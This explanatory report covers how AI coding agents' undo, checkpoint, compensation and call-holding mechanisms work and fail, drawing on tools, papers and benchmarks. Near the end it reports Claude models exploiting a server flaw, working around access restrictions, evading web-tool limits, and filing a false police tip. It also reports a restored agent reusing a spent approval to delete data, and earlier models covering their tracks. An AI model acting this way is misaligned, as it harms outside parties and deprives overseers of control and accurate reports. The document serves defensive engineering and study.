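The last condition rules out some combinations of plans that are safe separately. Suppose a company wants to keep both a normal release process, in which approval comes before deployment, and an emergency process, in which deployment comes first and a report follows. The rules forbid deploying first and getting approval afterwards. If the harness allows deployment as the first step, it can no longer complete a normal release. If it blocks that step, an emergency release becomes impossible. No single set of permissions keeps both plans available, so the harness has to reject the combination.

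To check the conditions, the harness needs a record that the agent can't alter and that a restore doesn't rewind. The record has to contain the required results, the authorisations already given, the progress of each call and the rules that apply to calls still under way. It must also show which calls refer to the same action. If a restored agent asks to "approve purchase 42", the harness can't tell from the text alone whether this is the old request or a new one. Zheng and colleagues proved that two situations with the same calls and authorisations can require opposite decisions if they differ in which calls refer to the same action. If another call goes through before the restore takes effect, the decision may be out of date and the harness has to check again.

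These rules also limit how an agent can explore alternatives. While two branches are exclusive options, the first to take a controlled outside action, such as a payment, is selected, and the harness blocks such actions in the other. Parallel attempts can therefore edit their own copies of files freely, but they should delay outside actions until one attempt is selected.

The guarantee requires every controlled action to pass through the harness, and someone has to list the possible actions and their order in advance. That suits purchasing better than open-ended programming, where nobody knows beforehand which commands the agent will run. Keeping the log of outside actions separate from the checkpoint and showing it to the agent after each restore is a simpler precaution that still works for programming. Crab similarly gives a restored agent the stored responses to completed actions so that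 the agent doesn't repeat them, according to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a formal specification of how saved workflows should resume.

### Cost, coverage and real environments

The measurements above suggest that the time checkpoints take is rarely a problem unless the agent goes back constantly, but the memory they use can be. In deep searches with DeltaBox, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints when Dong and colleagues set no limit. It stayed flat when they deleted checkpoints that the search could no longer reach and made none for steps that only read files.

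Installation may be a bigger obstacle. DeltaBox and YoloFS add code to the Linux kernel, and Planarian relies on ZFS. A developer on Windows or a Mac would have to run the agent in a Linux virtual machine. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) presents a common interface to several checkpoint systems, so a harness developer could add support for that interface once and switch checkpoint systems later.

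Checkpoints also need cleaning up. The documentation for Crabbox, a tool that runs commands on rented machines, warns that checkpoints may contain passwords, logs and caches, and tells users to delete those they no longer need. Users can't delete checkpoints stored as Cloudflare container snapshots, which expire 30 days after they were created or last restored. If one of these snapshots contains a password, the user has to change that password.

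A checkpoint may also miss part of what the agent changed. AgentRewind restores only the project folder, and DeltaBox only the folder it manages, so a settings file in the user's home folder would keep the agent's edits. The best remedy is to cover the whole disk, as SPROUT does. With a narrower system, the harness can block writes outside the saved area, so that the agent gets an error instead of leaving a change that nobody will find.

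Open network connections are harder to save because only one end is on the machine. If a program had an open connection to the staging database at the checkpoint, the database server may have closed the connection or completed the program's last request by the time the program is restored. DeltaBox handles connections to the model in a separate program that it doesn't rewind. After a restore, it can repeat harmless requests such as package downloads. It can't safely repeat database writes, which need support from the database itself. For other connections, it is safest to close them before saving and reconnect afterwards.

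Even a successful attempt can cause conflicts if the developer has kept working. Suppose the agent spends two hours in its copy while the developer edits one of the same files in the original. BranchFS avoids conflicts by making the original read-only while branches exist, but few developers would accept being locked out of their project for that long. YoloFS leaves the original open, but when the developer commits the agent's work, it replaces each changed file with the agent's version. The developer's newer edits to that file would be lost unless someone noticed them before the commit.

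Git handles this better for text files. It compares both versions with their common starting point, combines edits to different lines and reports a conflict when edits overlap. Git doesn't check whether the combined code works, so the agent should rerun the tests after merging. In the checkout case, applying only the two-line fix to the current version of the file would be enough, and a smaller change is less likely to conflict.

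Finally, some work fails in a sandbox. Zhong and colleagues linked 41 of their 290 accident reports to sandboxes that were too strict for the work or too loose to protect the files inside them. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors. Repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. YoloFS partly avoids this problem because the agent works with the real files and installed programs, and YoloFS holds back only the agent's changes.

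Staging files doesn't help if the agent needs a real service or realistic traffic. For example, a small copy of the shop with a simulated payment service might never reproduce the checkout timeouts. The agent could still write and test most of its code in a copy and use the shared staging system only for the measurements. It needs to keep a provenance record of what it does there, because restoring a local checkpoint won't undo those actions.

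## How the undo functions of current coding tools perform

The systems compared above are mostly research prototypes, but developers' everyday coding tools already have undo functions. Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI have a `/rewind` command, while Cursor and Microsoft's VS Code let the user restore a checkpoint. Anthropic encourages users to tell Claude to try something risky and rewind if it fails, instead of planning every move carefully.

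That is good advice for an attempt that only edits source files, but in the checkout case, rewinding would clean up at most two of the eight leftovers.

### What each tool restores

Claude Code copies a file before one of its editing tools changes it, and creates a checkpoint whenever the user sends a prompt. The user can return the files, the conversation or both to a checkpoint. Anthropic warns that rewinding doesn't undo changes made by shell commands. It deletes `load_test.py` if the agent created the script with an editing tool, but leaves it if the agent used a shell command. In its documentation for the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code, Anthropic adds an exception for files changed by shell commands if an editing tool also changed them in the main conversation.

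Gemini CLI has two undo functions. The first, described in Google's *Rewind*, offers the same three choices as Claude Code and also reverts only changes made with the AI's editing tools. The second is `/restore`, which users have to switch on. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI saves the whole project in a separate git repository before an editing tool changes a file, and `/restore` returns every project file to that state. This should also undo later changes made through the shell, although shell commands don't trigger checkpoints themselves. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that Google moved individual users to its newer Antigravity CLI in June 2026, but that business customers and holders of paid keys can still use Gemini CLI.

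VS Code takes a snapshot of the affected workspace files before each request. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* is the most explicit of the four makers' guides about what a restore does not undo: completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments and changes to outside services. For those, it refers users to Git and to each service's recovery controls.

Cursor publishes the least detail. Its checkpoints track the agent's changes to the codebase but not the user's manual edits, and its documentation doesn't mention the shell. The company confirms in the forum thread *Cursor 3* that checkpoints in that version work as before.

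| Function | Edits made through the shell | Files outside the project | Running processes | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/rewind` | no, unless an editing tool also changed the file | not stated | no | yes, if the user chooses |
| Cursor, Restore Checkpoint | not stated | not stated | no | not stated |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | no | not stated | no | yes, if the user chooses |
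| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | yes, in project files, if they came after the checkpoint | no | no | yes |
| VS Code, Restore Checkpoint | no | no | no | yes |

None of the makers discusses running processes. The "no" entries in that column are inferred from the makers' descriptions, which say that each function restores files and, in most cases, the conversation. The Redis server in the checkout case would keep running after any of these undo functions was used.

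### One checkpoint for a whole job

The timing of checkpoints is a problem even when they cover the right files. Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code create one for each prompt. The developer in the checkout case sent a single prompt, so the only checkpoint was made before the agent started work. Restoring it removes the two-line fix along with the script and the config lines.

Gemini CLI's `/restore` has a checkpoint for each file edit, but the fix came last, so restoring the files to their state before the cache would still remove the fix. The agent should go back when it gives up on the cache, but by default nobody is asked at that point. A program built with Anthropic's Agent SDK can call the rewind function itself, but only to return to the point where a prompt was given. Rewinding also leaves the conversation unchanged, so the program has to tell the model that its edits are gone.

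VS Code has a better option when the user works with GitHub's Copilot agent in the editor window. It marks each edit as pending until the user keeps or undoes it. The developer could reject the three config lines and keep the fix. But Microsoft notes that changes made through terminal commands and scripts don't appear among the pending edits.

### Wide and narrow restores

Restoring the whole project removes more of the agent's leftovers, but also more of the user's work. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, originally restored the entire workspace to a snapshot. This undid changes made by shell commands, but it also reverted the user's manual edits and deleted every file created since the snapshot. Gemini CLI's `/restore` poses a similar risk because it reverts all project files, whoever changed them.

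Copilot CLI now has a restore function that, according to GitHub, reverts only files that Copilot changed and skips any file whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote. If the developer had corrected a currency code in `config/app.yaml` after the agent's edit, Copilot would leave the whole file alone, including the agent's three lines. Someone would have to remove those lines by hand or ask the agent for a targeted edit.

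The same help page still has the old warning that rewinding reverts manual edits and shell changes, directly above the description of the new behaviour. A user who reads only the warning will expect rewinding to undo those changes, but it now leaves them in place.

Some tools can undo more than the four in the table. Hermes Agent, by Nous Research, also takes a snapshot before destructive shell commands such as `rm` and `mv`, so covering shell edits is technically possible and leaving them out is a design choice. Nous Research leaves the feature off by default because most users never roll back and the snapshots take up space. Replit hosts the project as well as the agent, and users can choose to include the database in a rollback. As with any restore of a shared database, this risks losing other people's newer entries.

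### Sub-agents, links and faults

Many coding agents hand part of a job to sub-agents, which work in their own conversations and report back. Claude Code usually leaves a sub-agent's edits out of the session's checkpoints, and Anthropic tells users to revert them with git. Cursor has the same problem, which the company calls a known issue in a 2026 thread, *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*. It recommends `git reset`, which can also discard the user's uncommitted work, depending on the options.

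Claude Code also skips links when it restores files, and warns the user when it does. This affects projects that use pnpm, a package manager that relies on links. The behavior is recent. Anthropic notes for the Agent SDK that, before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through links. An undo could therefore have altered files elsewhere on the disk, much as the cleanup script with the 614 junctions did.

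Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default it deletes those snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Undo sometimes fails. In *Revert changes not actually reverting*, Cursor confirmed a bug that stopped the revert button from restoring files for some users. In *Critical Data Loss Bug*, it acknowledged an issue in which undo deletes files instead of reverting the changes in them. _Z11 reports in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* that Undo then did nothing and showed no error. This case is less certain because Google's representative couldn't reproduce the problem.

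### What users report about 50 systems

Individual threads don't show whether such failures are typical. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence on 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 platforms that run agents over long periods, and 12 research prototypes. He fixed the search and grading rules before collecting any data, so the results couldn't influence them, and logged 21 later departures from the plan. The evidence ends on 9 November 2026.

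The study covers eight recovery mechanisms:

- resuming from a checkpoint
- retrying after an error or timeout
- rolling back the agent's own changes
- compensating for effects in outside systems
- checking results before accepting them
- asking a person for approval
- sandboxing
- keeping trace logs that help with recovery

For each system and mechanism, Hapuarachchi recorded the strongest evidence on a five-level scale. The lowest level means that the search found nothing. The next three mean that someone has documented the mechanism, demonstrated it in an example, or measured it in a paper or benchmark. The top level requires a report by an identifiable person who used the mechanism in a real run. Feature requests and general statements about how someone works don't count.

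In 128 reports, the harnesses and platforms reached the top step. The run recovered fully in 19 of these and partly in 54, recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Of the 27 reports of resuming from a checkpoint, 1 ended in full recovery, 13 in partial recovery, and 13 in failure. Some users could resume only after deleting stale lock files that the interrupted run had left behind. Rollback led to full recovery in 1 of 15 reports. Trace logs did better, with no outright failures. No harness offered a way to compensate for an agent's outside actions.

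Only the 15 rollback reports are directly about undo. Resuming a crashed session continues an attempt rather than removing it.

### How undo went wrong in Aider and Kilo Code

In two of the rollback cases, an undo function worked as designed and still caused a loss. Aider is a coding agent that uses the project's git history for undo. According to Aider's *Git integration*, it commits every edit it makes. Before editing a file, it commits any uncommitted changes by the user to keep them separate from its own. Yet Hapuarachchi cites a user who ran `/undo` on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work.

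The likely cause is work that the user did after Aider's commit. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, an analysis of the source code of several agents, finds that Aider undoes an edit with `git checkout HEAD~1`, which restores files from the commit before the latest one. This overwrites any changes the user has since made to those files, as in the earlier example of the timeout and the currency code. Aider's precaution protects only what the user wrote before the agent's edit, and git can't recover the later changes because they were never committed.

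In Kilo Code, another coding agent, a user found that revert undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents. Kilo takes snapshots before and after each model call in an agent's turn and stores them in a separate git repository. A sub-agent makes its own model calls in its own conversation. Claude Code and Cursor also fail to undo sub-agents' edits, so Kilo's revert probably follows only the main conversation's record of changes and misses the files that sub-agents edited.

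Reverting only some of the changes to a project can be worse than reverting none. If a sub-agent renamed a function and the main agent updated the code that calls it, reverting only the main agent's edits leaves calls to a function that no longer exists.

### How much weight the counts can bear

One full recovery in 15 doesn't establish that undo fails over 90% of the time. Of the 128 reports, 98 rest on GitHub issues alone, which over-represent failures, as the accident reports do. The study also records a single grade for each system and mechanism, regardless of how many times the undo worked or how many users had problems with it.

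Comparisons between mechanisms have a similar weakness. Users tend to mention undo in an issue because it failed, whereas they may mention a log because it helped them find the fault.

Language models also did most of the grading. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each graded all 50 systems without seeing the other's grades, and they agreed in 298 of 400 cases. Models then settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi checked every final grade and outcome against the evidence. No second person graded the systems independently. Some labels may be wrong, but relabelling a few of the 15 rollback reports would matter less than the bias in who reports.

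The study establishes that undo has failed on real work in a range of tools. The toolmakers' documentation is stronger evidence of undo's limits, because it doesn't depend on which users report problems. An undo function that doesn't cover servers, packages or databases will leave them behind, however reliably it restores files.

### Undo in place of cleanup

Undo is a reasonable way to discard an attempt if the agent made all its changes with its editing tools, in response to one prompt, and nobody has changed those files since. Asking for one approach per prompt gives each attempt its own checkpoint. Committing first protects existing work, and running `git status` afterwards shows some of what the undo missed.

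The agent has to clean up anything else itself, and it should do so before the user rewinds the conversation. Google warns that rewinding makes the model lose all memory of the removed part. In the checkout case, that part contains the only mention of the Redis server and the rented database.

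## Undoing calls to outside systems

Restoring a snapshot of the developer's machine cannot undo three of the eight leftovers in the checkout case: the column in the shared staging database, the rented database copy and the support ticket. Each is stored by the service that received the original request, so undoing it takes another request to that service.

A harness can handle outside calls in three ways while an agent tries out approaches. It can hold each call until the agent has chosen an approach, then send that approach's calls and drop the others. It can send every call immediately and compensate for the unwanted ones later. None of the coding harnesses in Hapuarachchi's survey supports this second option. Or it can prevent the agent from making outside calls while it explores.

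### Sagas

Compensation is much older than AI agents. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method called the saga for long-running database work. A single long transaction can slow down everyone who needs the same data. A saga therefore splits the work into short transactions, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026). Each one takes effect immediately and has a paired action that can offset it. If the saga can't finish, the system runs the paired actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For a saga that gives up after three steps, the full sequence is

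T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

where each C compensates for the T with the same number. The drawback is that other people can see a step, and start to rely on it, before the system compensates for it.

The agent's database attempt in the checkout case fits this pattern:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rent a copy of the staging database | Delete the copy |
| 2 | Add the column `cached_total` to the shared staging database | Drop the column |
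| 3 | Open a support ticket asking for more connections | Withdraw the request |

When the agent gives up on the database, it starts with the ticket and tells the provider that the shop no longer needs more connections. If nobody has acted on the request, the agent doesn't need to do anything else about the ticket, though both messages stay on file. If a support engineer has already raised the limit, the agent also has to ask the provider to restore the old one. Undoing the steps in reverse order is useful because later steps may refer to earlier ones. For example, if the ticket mentions the rented copy as evidence, the engineer may still be looking at the copy, so the agent shouldn't delete it before withdrawing the request.

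The agent next tries to drop the column. Suppose a colleague has meanwhile built a view (a saved query) that reads `cached_total`. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, does not allow dropping a column that a view depends on, so the compensation fails halfway. The agent has withdrawn the ticket, but the column is still there and the rented copy is still costing money.

Trying again won't help, because the view will still be there. PostgreSQL's `CASCADE` option would drop the column along with everything that depends on it, including the colleague's view. The agent should leave the column, tell the developer which view uses it, and go on to delete the rented copy, which doesn't depend on the column. It should also record each compensation as it completes. Otherwise, it might send the provider a second withdrawal when it resumes after a crash.

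### Agent systems that compensate

Perera and colleagues built RAC as an addition to existing agent frameworks. It logs every tool call and its result. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then prompts a language model for an alternative tool, and finally compensates for the completed calls. Compensation requires each tool's counterpart, such as `cancelFlight` for `bookFlight`. RAC checks the tool's own definition for the counterpart, then a list from the developer, and prompts a model only if neither has it. It also has to find the counterpart's inputs, such as the confirmation number from the booking when cancelling a flight.

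On complex problems from two benchmarks, RAC improved on recovery methods that rely on a language model by a factor of 1.5 to 8 or more in both time and tokens. These figures don't measure how many unwanted effects remained.

RAC would need several changes to clean up the checkout case. It reacts to errors, but every call in the database attempt succeeded and only the idea behind the attempt was wrong, so the agent or the developer would have to tell it that the attempt was over. Its published procedure also covers every completed action in the log, so it would need a separate log for each attempt to avoid undoing work the agent wants to keep. Finally, it stops at the first compensation that fails, so in the example above it would report the problem with the column and leave the rented copy running.

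RAC's riskiest assumption is that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. If nobody has specified how to withdraw a support ticket, RAC treats the ticket as harmless. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It would be safer to treat an unknown tool as irreversible until someone classifies it.

SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, relies more on the model. According to Perera and colleagues, it drafts a plan for the whole task, has a person check the plan, and has a model write code that includes a compensation for each step. This works only if the outside services offer suitable reverse operations and the model matches each one to the right step and inputs. If something unexpected happens, SagaLLM makes a new plan, which can lead to an expensive loop of replanning.

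Compensation doesn't always improve results. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's list of compensations on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. With six models tested in each business, the adaptation scored higher than an unprotected agent in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The two strongest models did worse with it in all three businesses. An adaptation may not perform like the original, so this is only indirect evidence about SagaLLM.

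STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud systems, uses a separate agent to undo its actions. Kang and colleagues describe how it divides a repair into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. The undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and uses a severity score to decide whether to reverse them. This assumes that STRATUS can save and restore the state of the system it repairs, which a shop can't do with its hosting provider's ticket queue. The score could also miss harmless-looking leftovers, such as an unused database column, because they don't make an outage any worse.

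### Holding calls until the attempt is chosen

Compensation cannot undo an email that someone has read. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats calls differently depending on their effects. The system places an adapter, a small piece of code, in front of each tool. The adapter specifies which resource a call affects and whether its effect is reversible. If an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails the customer, Atomix makes the reservations immediately but holds the email and notifies the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

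Before it makes a group of actions final, Atomix also checks that no earlier work on the same resource is still under way. This matters when several agents work at once, because one may be about to cancel an order while another changes its delivery address.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the holding mechanism in 500 trials. In each, an agent made a request to send a message, but the attempt then had to be abandoned, for example because a tool failed or another approach was chosen. The table shows how many unwanted messages were sent.

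| Method | Unwanted messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating calls | 200 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly classified | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two other methods that hold messages back also let no unwanted messages through, but they needed more code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 messages in matching trials where the message was wanted.

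Atomix had less of an advantage in ordinary recovery. On simulated retail tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each call, GPT-4.1 cleanly finished 17 of 30 tasks with Atomix, 16 with checkpoint restoration, and at most 2 with each of the other methods.

Atomix works with outside services as they are, but they need to offer a way to reverse any call it lets through. It also relies on developers to describe every tool correctly, as the 300 messages in the misclassified case show. A call that bypasses the adapters, such as a web request from a shell script, gets no protection. If an attempt ends with two held emails, the first may go out before the second fails, and Atomix can then only report that it sent one of them.

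*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines holding outside actions with a check of the whole attempt. It keeps local changes in a separate copy and puts outside actions in an outbox. Before committing, it checks how the pending actions came about. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks acceptable alone, but Cordon can detect that the message derives from a file containing a secret. If the check fails, Cordon discards the local changes and cancels the messages still in the outbox.

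In all 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful action, an unprotected agent carried out that action. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 of the actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45, including a cleanup command that would have deleted more files than its policy allowed. These were security tests rather than abandoned attempts, and Chen and colleagues also wrote the rules that defined a violation. The result shows that Cordon enforces rules well once someone has written them. Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks from two benchmarks.

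Cordon assumes that an outside call can wait and that the tool can describe what it will do. If a crash occurs after a message has gone out, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first delivery didn't complete. Otherwise, it leaves the case for review or compensation.

Holding doesn't work when the agent needs the reply. The support ticket in the checkout case was a test of whether more connections would stop the timeouts, and the agent can't learn the result while the ticket is in an outbox. Likewise, the agent can't measure the rented database's query times until the database exists. Holding is better suited to the last steps of a task, such as notifying a customer or paying for the option the agent has chosen.

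### Exploring without outside calls

An agent can sometimes run the same experiment without affecting anyone else. In the checkout case, the agent had already rented a private copy of the staging database when it added the column to the shared one. If it had added the column to the copy instead, deleting the copy would have removed the column, and no colleague could have built a view on it.

POLAR can enforce this kind of restraint by checking, before a call goes out, whether it can be undone. Someone first describes each tool's effects and how to reverse them. POLAR then searches for a series of actions that would undo the call and scores the series by its weakest step, from 0 for irreversible to 1 for fully reversible. If the score is below 0.80, POLAR blocks the call. Like the compensation pairs in RAC, the series is only a plan, and POLAR doesn't prove that it would work.

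This is too strict as a permanent rule. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, mostly for weaker models on airline tasks. The score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213 with gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, probably because customers often want something irreversible and an agent that refuses fails the task. The rule makes more sense while an agent is choosing an approach, because the agent can make the irreversible call later if the chosen approach needs it.

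### When the reply is lost

Compensation is only appropriate if the original call took effect, and the agent may not know whether it did. In the subscription renewal described earlier, the charge goes through but the confirmation never arrives, which is called a lost acknowledgement. When the agent doesn't know whether a charge went through, retrying may charge the customer twice, and giving up and issuing a refund may pay back money that was never taken.

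UndoBench, which Sah and colleagues released in October 2026, measures how agents cope with this. It runs each workflow in pairs with the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. The main score is the conditional recovery rate:

conditional recovery = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the normal run succeeds

In the main study, the simulated service carried out the request but its reply was lost. Agents succeeded in 83.54% of normal runs, but their conditional recovery rate, which separates failure to recover from inability to do the task, was only 46.72%. When agents used naive retries, repeating a failed call up to three times, 53.33% of trials ended with a duplicate effect such as a second charge.

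The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sah and colleagues then repeated it with two commercial models. The table gives all results as percentages.

| | Normal success | Recovery, naive retries | Recovery, idempotency keys | Duplicates, naive retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models | 83.54 | 42.77 | 53.49 | 53.33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.69 | 21.08 | 33.33 | 65.62 |
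| GLM-5.2 | 77.71 | 21.89 | 33.07 | 51.25 |

The commercial models were no better at recovering, although neither is among the strongest available today. Part of the problem is the retry rule, which repeats a call without checking whether the first one worked.

An idempotency key is a label sent with a request so that the receiver carries it out only once, even if it arrives twice. Keys appear to help only modestly in the table because the simulated services recognised them in just 3 of the study's 12 workflows. In those three, there were no duplicates and recovery was 100%, up from 40% for the subscription renewal and 65% for a bank transfer. In five workflows with no protection, every naive retry trial produced a duplicate. With so few workflows, the overall gain from keys was not statistically significant.

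In a follow-up experiment, Sah and colleagues had every service recognise keys. The commercial models then recovered in 97.24% of cases and caused no duplicates. The remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses. A harness developer can attach a key to every request, but only the company that runs the service can make the service recognise it.

If a service ignores keys, the agent can check what happened before it retries. In four more complex workflows with the commercial models, checking first raised recovery after a lost reply from 43.13% to 75.00%. It helped less when the fault occurred partway through a change, raising recovery from 0% to 25.89%. All of that gain came from one cloud workflow, where the agent could see that the new service was already running. In a storage workflow, the agent couldn't see the partial upload and sent the data again.

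A single check can also mislead. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that a service may correctly report no record of a payment while the original request is still on its way. If the agent retries then, both payments may go through. Keys can expire, after which the service no longer recognises a repeated request. The reply to a compensation can also be lost, so the agent doesn't know whether the refund went through.

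Zhu and colleagues built a planner that decides whether to check, wait, retry, compensate or ask a person, based on a detailed description of how each service can behave. In 58 paired tests with two models, agents that received the planner's advice completed 30 tasks, and agents that received only the evidence completed 9. But in a separate test without language models, three simpler rule-based methods each completed 28 of 37 tasks, the same number as the planner. A harness developer may get most of the benefit from fixed rules about checking and waiting.

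An agent can prepare for a lost reply before it makes a call. For example, if it chooses a unique name for a database before renting it, such as `checkout-test-0412`, it can search the account for that name even if the provider's reply containing the database's ID is lost. Deleting a database by name is also safe to repeat as long as nobody reuses the name, whereas repeating a refund could pay the customer twice.

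### Repeated calls after a restore

Restoring a checkpoint can defeat idempotency keys. In an experiment reported in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026), Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, transferred money through a simulated bank that rejected any repeated reference number. A crash after the transfer sent the agent back to a checkpoint from before it. The agent had no memory of the payment, so it made the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

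Duplicate detection relies on requests being repeated exactly, as ordinary programs usually do, but a language model may word a request differently each time. This affects UndoBench's method of making keys, which calculates the key from the task and the contents of the call. If a restored agent rewords a support ticket, the new wording produces a new key and the provider gets two tickets. The method can also fail when a task requires two identical payments, because both get the same key and the service ignores the second.

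The harness can avoid both problems by assigning a key to each intended action and keeping the keys in a log that a restore doesn't rewind, but it still has to match the new call to the old one. ACRFence would have a second model compare each new call with a log of earlier ones. If they mean the same thing, the agent would receive the stored reply and the new call wouldn't be sent. If they differ in substance, for example in the recipient, the system would block the new call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. The researchers proposed this design but didn't build it, and the second model could misjudge whether two calls match.

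A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. In the same study, an agent used a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, then returned to a checkpoint where it still held the approval. When the service checked only that the approval was genuine, the agent could reuse it to delete another customer's data in both trials. The reuse failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

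### Effects that nobody can undo

Some actions have effects that no compensating action can remove. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

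Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the model filled out a form on the police website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police marked the tip as spam. On 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip, Anthropic told the police what had happened, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

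No tool call failed in this case, so a system like RAC, which acts only after an error, would not have responded. Deleting the model's local files would not have changed anything for the police. Cleanup here requires notifying the recipient, withdrawing the tip and correcting whatever followed from it.

Notifying the police has to come first, because only they can find out who has seen the tip. If a detective has contacted a witness because of it, the police need to correct the case file and may have to speak to the witness again. The longer the delay, the more people may have acted on false information. The spam label probably limited the damage, but Anthropic could not have counted on that.

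A person at the company should contact the police. If the agent used the same form to say that its first tip was false, the police would have two anonymous messages and no way to tell which to believe. A person can explain where the tip came from, identify the exact submission and answer questions.

An agent that broke into a server shouldn't go back in to remove what it left there, since that would be a second unauthorised entry. The owner needs to know what commands the agent ran so that they can inspect the server. If the agent obtained restricted data, the company can delete its copies and tell the owner, but it can't guarantee that nothing has already used the data. Shortened links may stay online until someone deletes them through the service that created them.

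Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents further such cases in those evaluations. A model that only needs to practise filling in forms can use a saved copy of the web page.

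## What to keep and report about a discarded attempt

Cleanup should undo what an abandoned attempt changed but keep a record of the attempt. The two are easy to confuse because a log file the agent wrote is also a leftover, so an agent that deletes everything it made may delete the only account of what it did. If an agent sent the police a false tip, for example, the company can tell them which tip was false only if it still has a record of what the agent sent.

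Cleanup becomes concealment when the user can no longer find out what the agent tried, what it changed and what it couldn't undo, even if the agent deleted its log only to tidy a folder. Most of this information can go in a log that the user can open. The agent should report anything it couldn't undo in its closing message, because users won't search a log for a problem they don't know about.

Deliberate concealment appears to be rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that earlier versions of the model covered their tracks after breaking rules in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. In a later document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no long-horizon deception or evasion of oversight.

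### Logs, failed commits and repaired files

Suppose an agent runs a script that changes 300 rows in the staging database and writes the old values to `changes.log`. The harness's log contains only the command and the message "300 rows updated". If the agent deletes `changes.log`, nobody can find out which values changed or restore them. The agent should move the file out of the project folder and tell the user where it is. If the file only repeats test output that the harness has already stored, deleting it loses nothing. The agent may have good reason to delete a log that contains a password, but it should tell the user that it wrote the password to disk.

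Rewriting git history to drop a failed commit is ordinary tidying if the commit is on the agent's own branch and nobody else has seen it. Git keeps a local list of where each branch has pointed, so someone can usually recover the commit for a few weeks. Once the agent has pushed the commit to a shared repository, colleagues may have built on it, so `git revert` is safer. It adds a new commit that reverses the old one and leaves both in the history.

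Sometimes an agent does have to change the history. In one task that Zhuang and colleagues used to test AgentRewind, the agent has to remove leaked credentials from every commit in a repository and recover teammates' lost work, which survives only in commits that no branch points to. Removing the credentials completely means deleting such commits, so an agent that does this first destroys the lost work permanently. The agent must also report which credentials it found, how it rewrote the history and what it recovered. The team then knows which credentials to replace, even though the repository no longer contains them.

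The third case is a silent repair. Suppose the agent accidentally overwrites `config/app.yaml`, notices ten minutes later and restores the file from a copy. Even if the contents match the original, a server that restarted during those ten minutes may have loaded the broken settings, and a developer who sees it misbehave has no reason to suspect the config file. The repair may also be imperfect, like the replacement test files in Zhuang and colleagues' case, which behaved like the originals but had different contents. The agent should state which file it broke, how long it was broken, and where the restored version came from. It doesn't need to mention a typo in its own scratch script.

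### How much to disclose

The argument for full disclosure is that users can't ask about something they have never heard of, so if the agent leaves anything out, they have to rely on its judgement of what matters.

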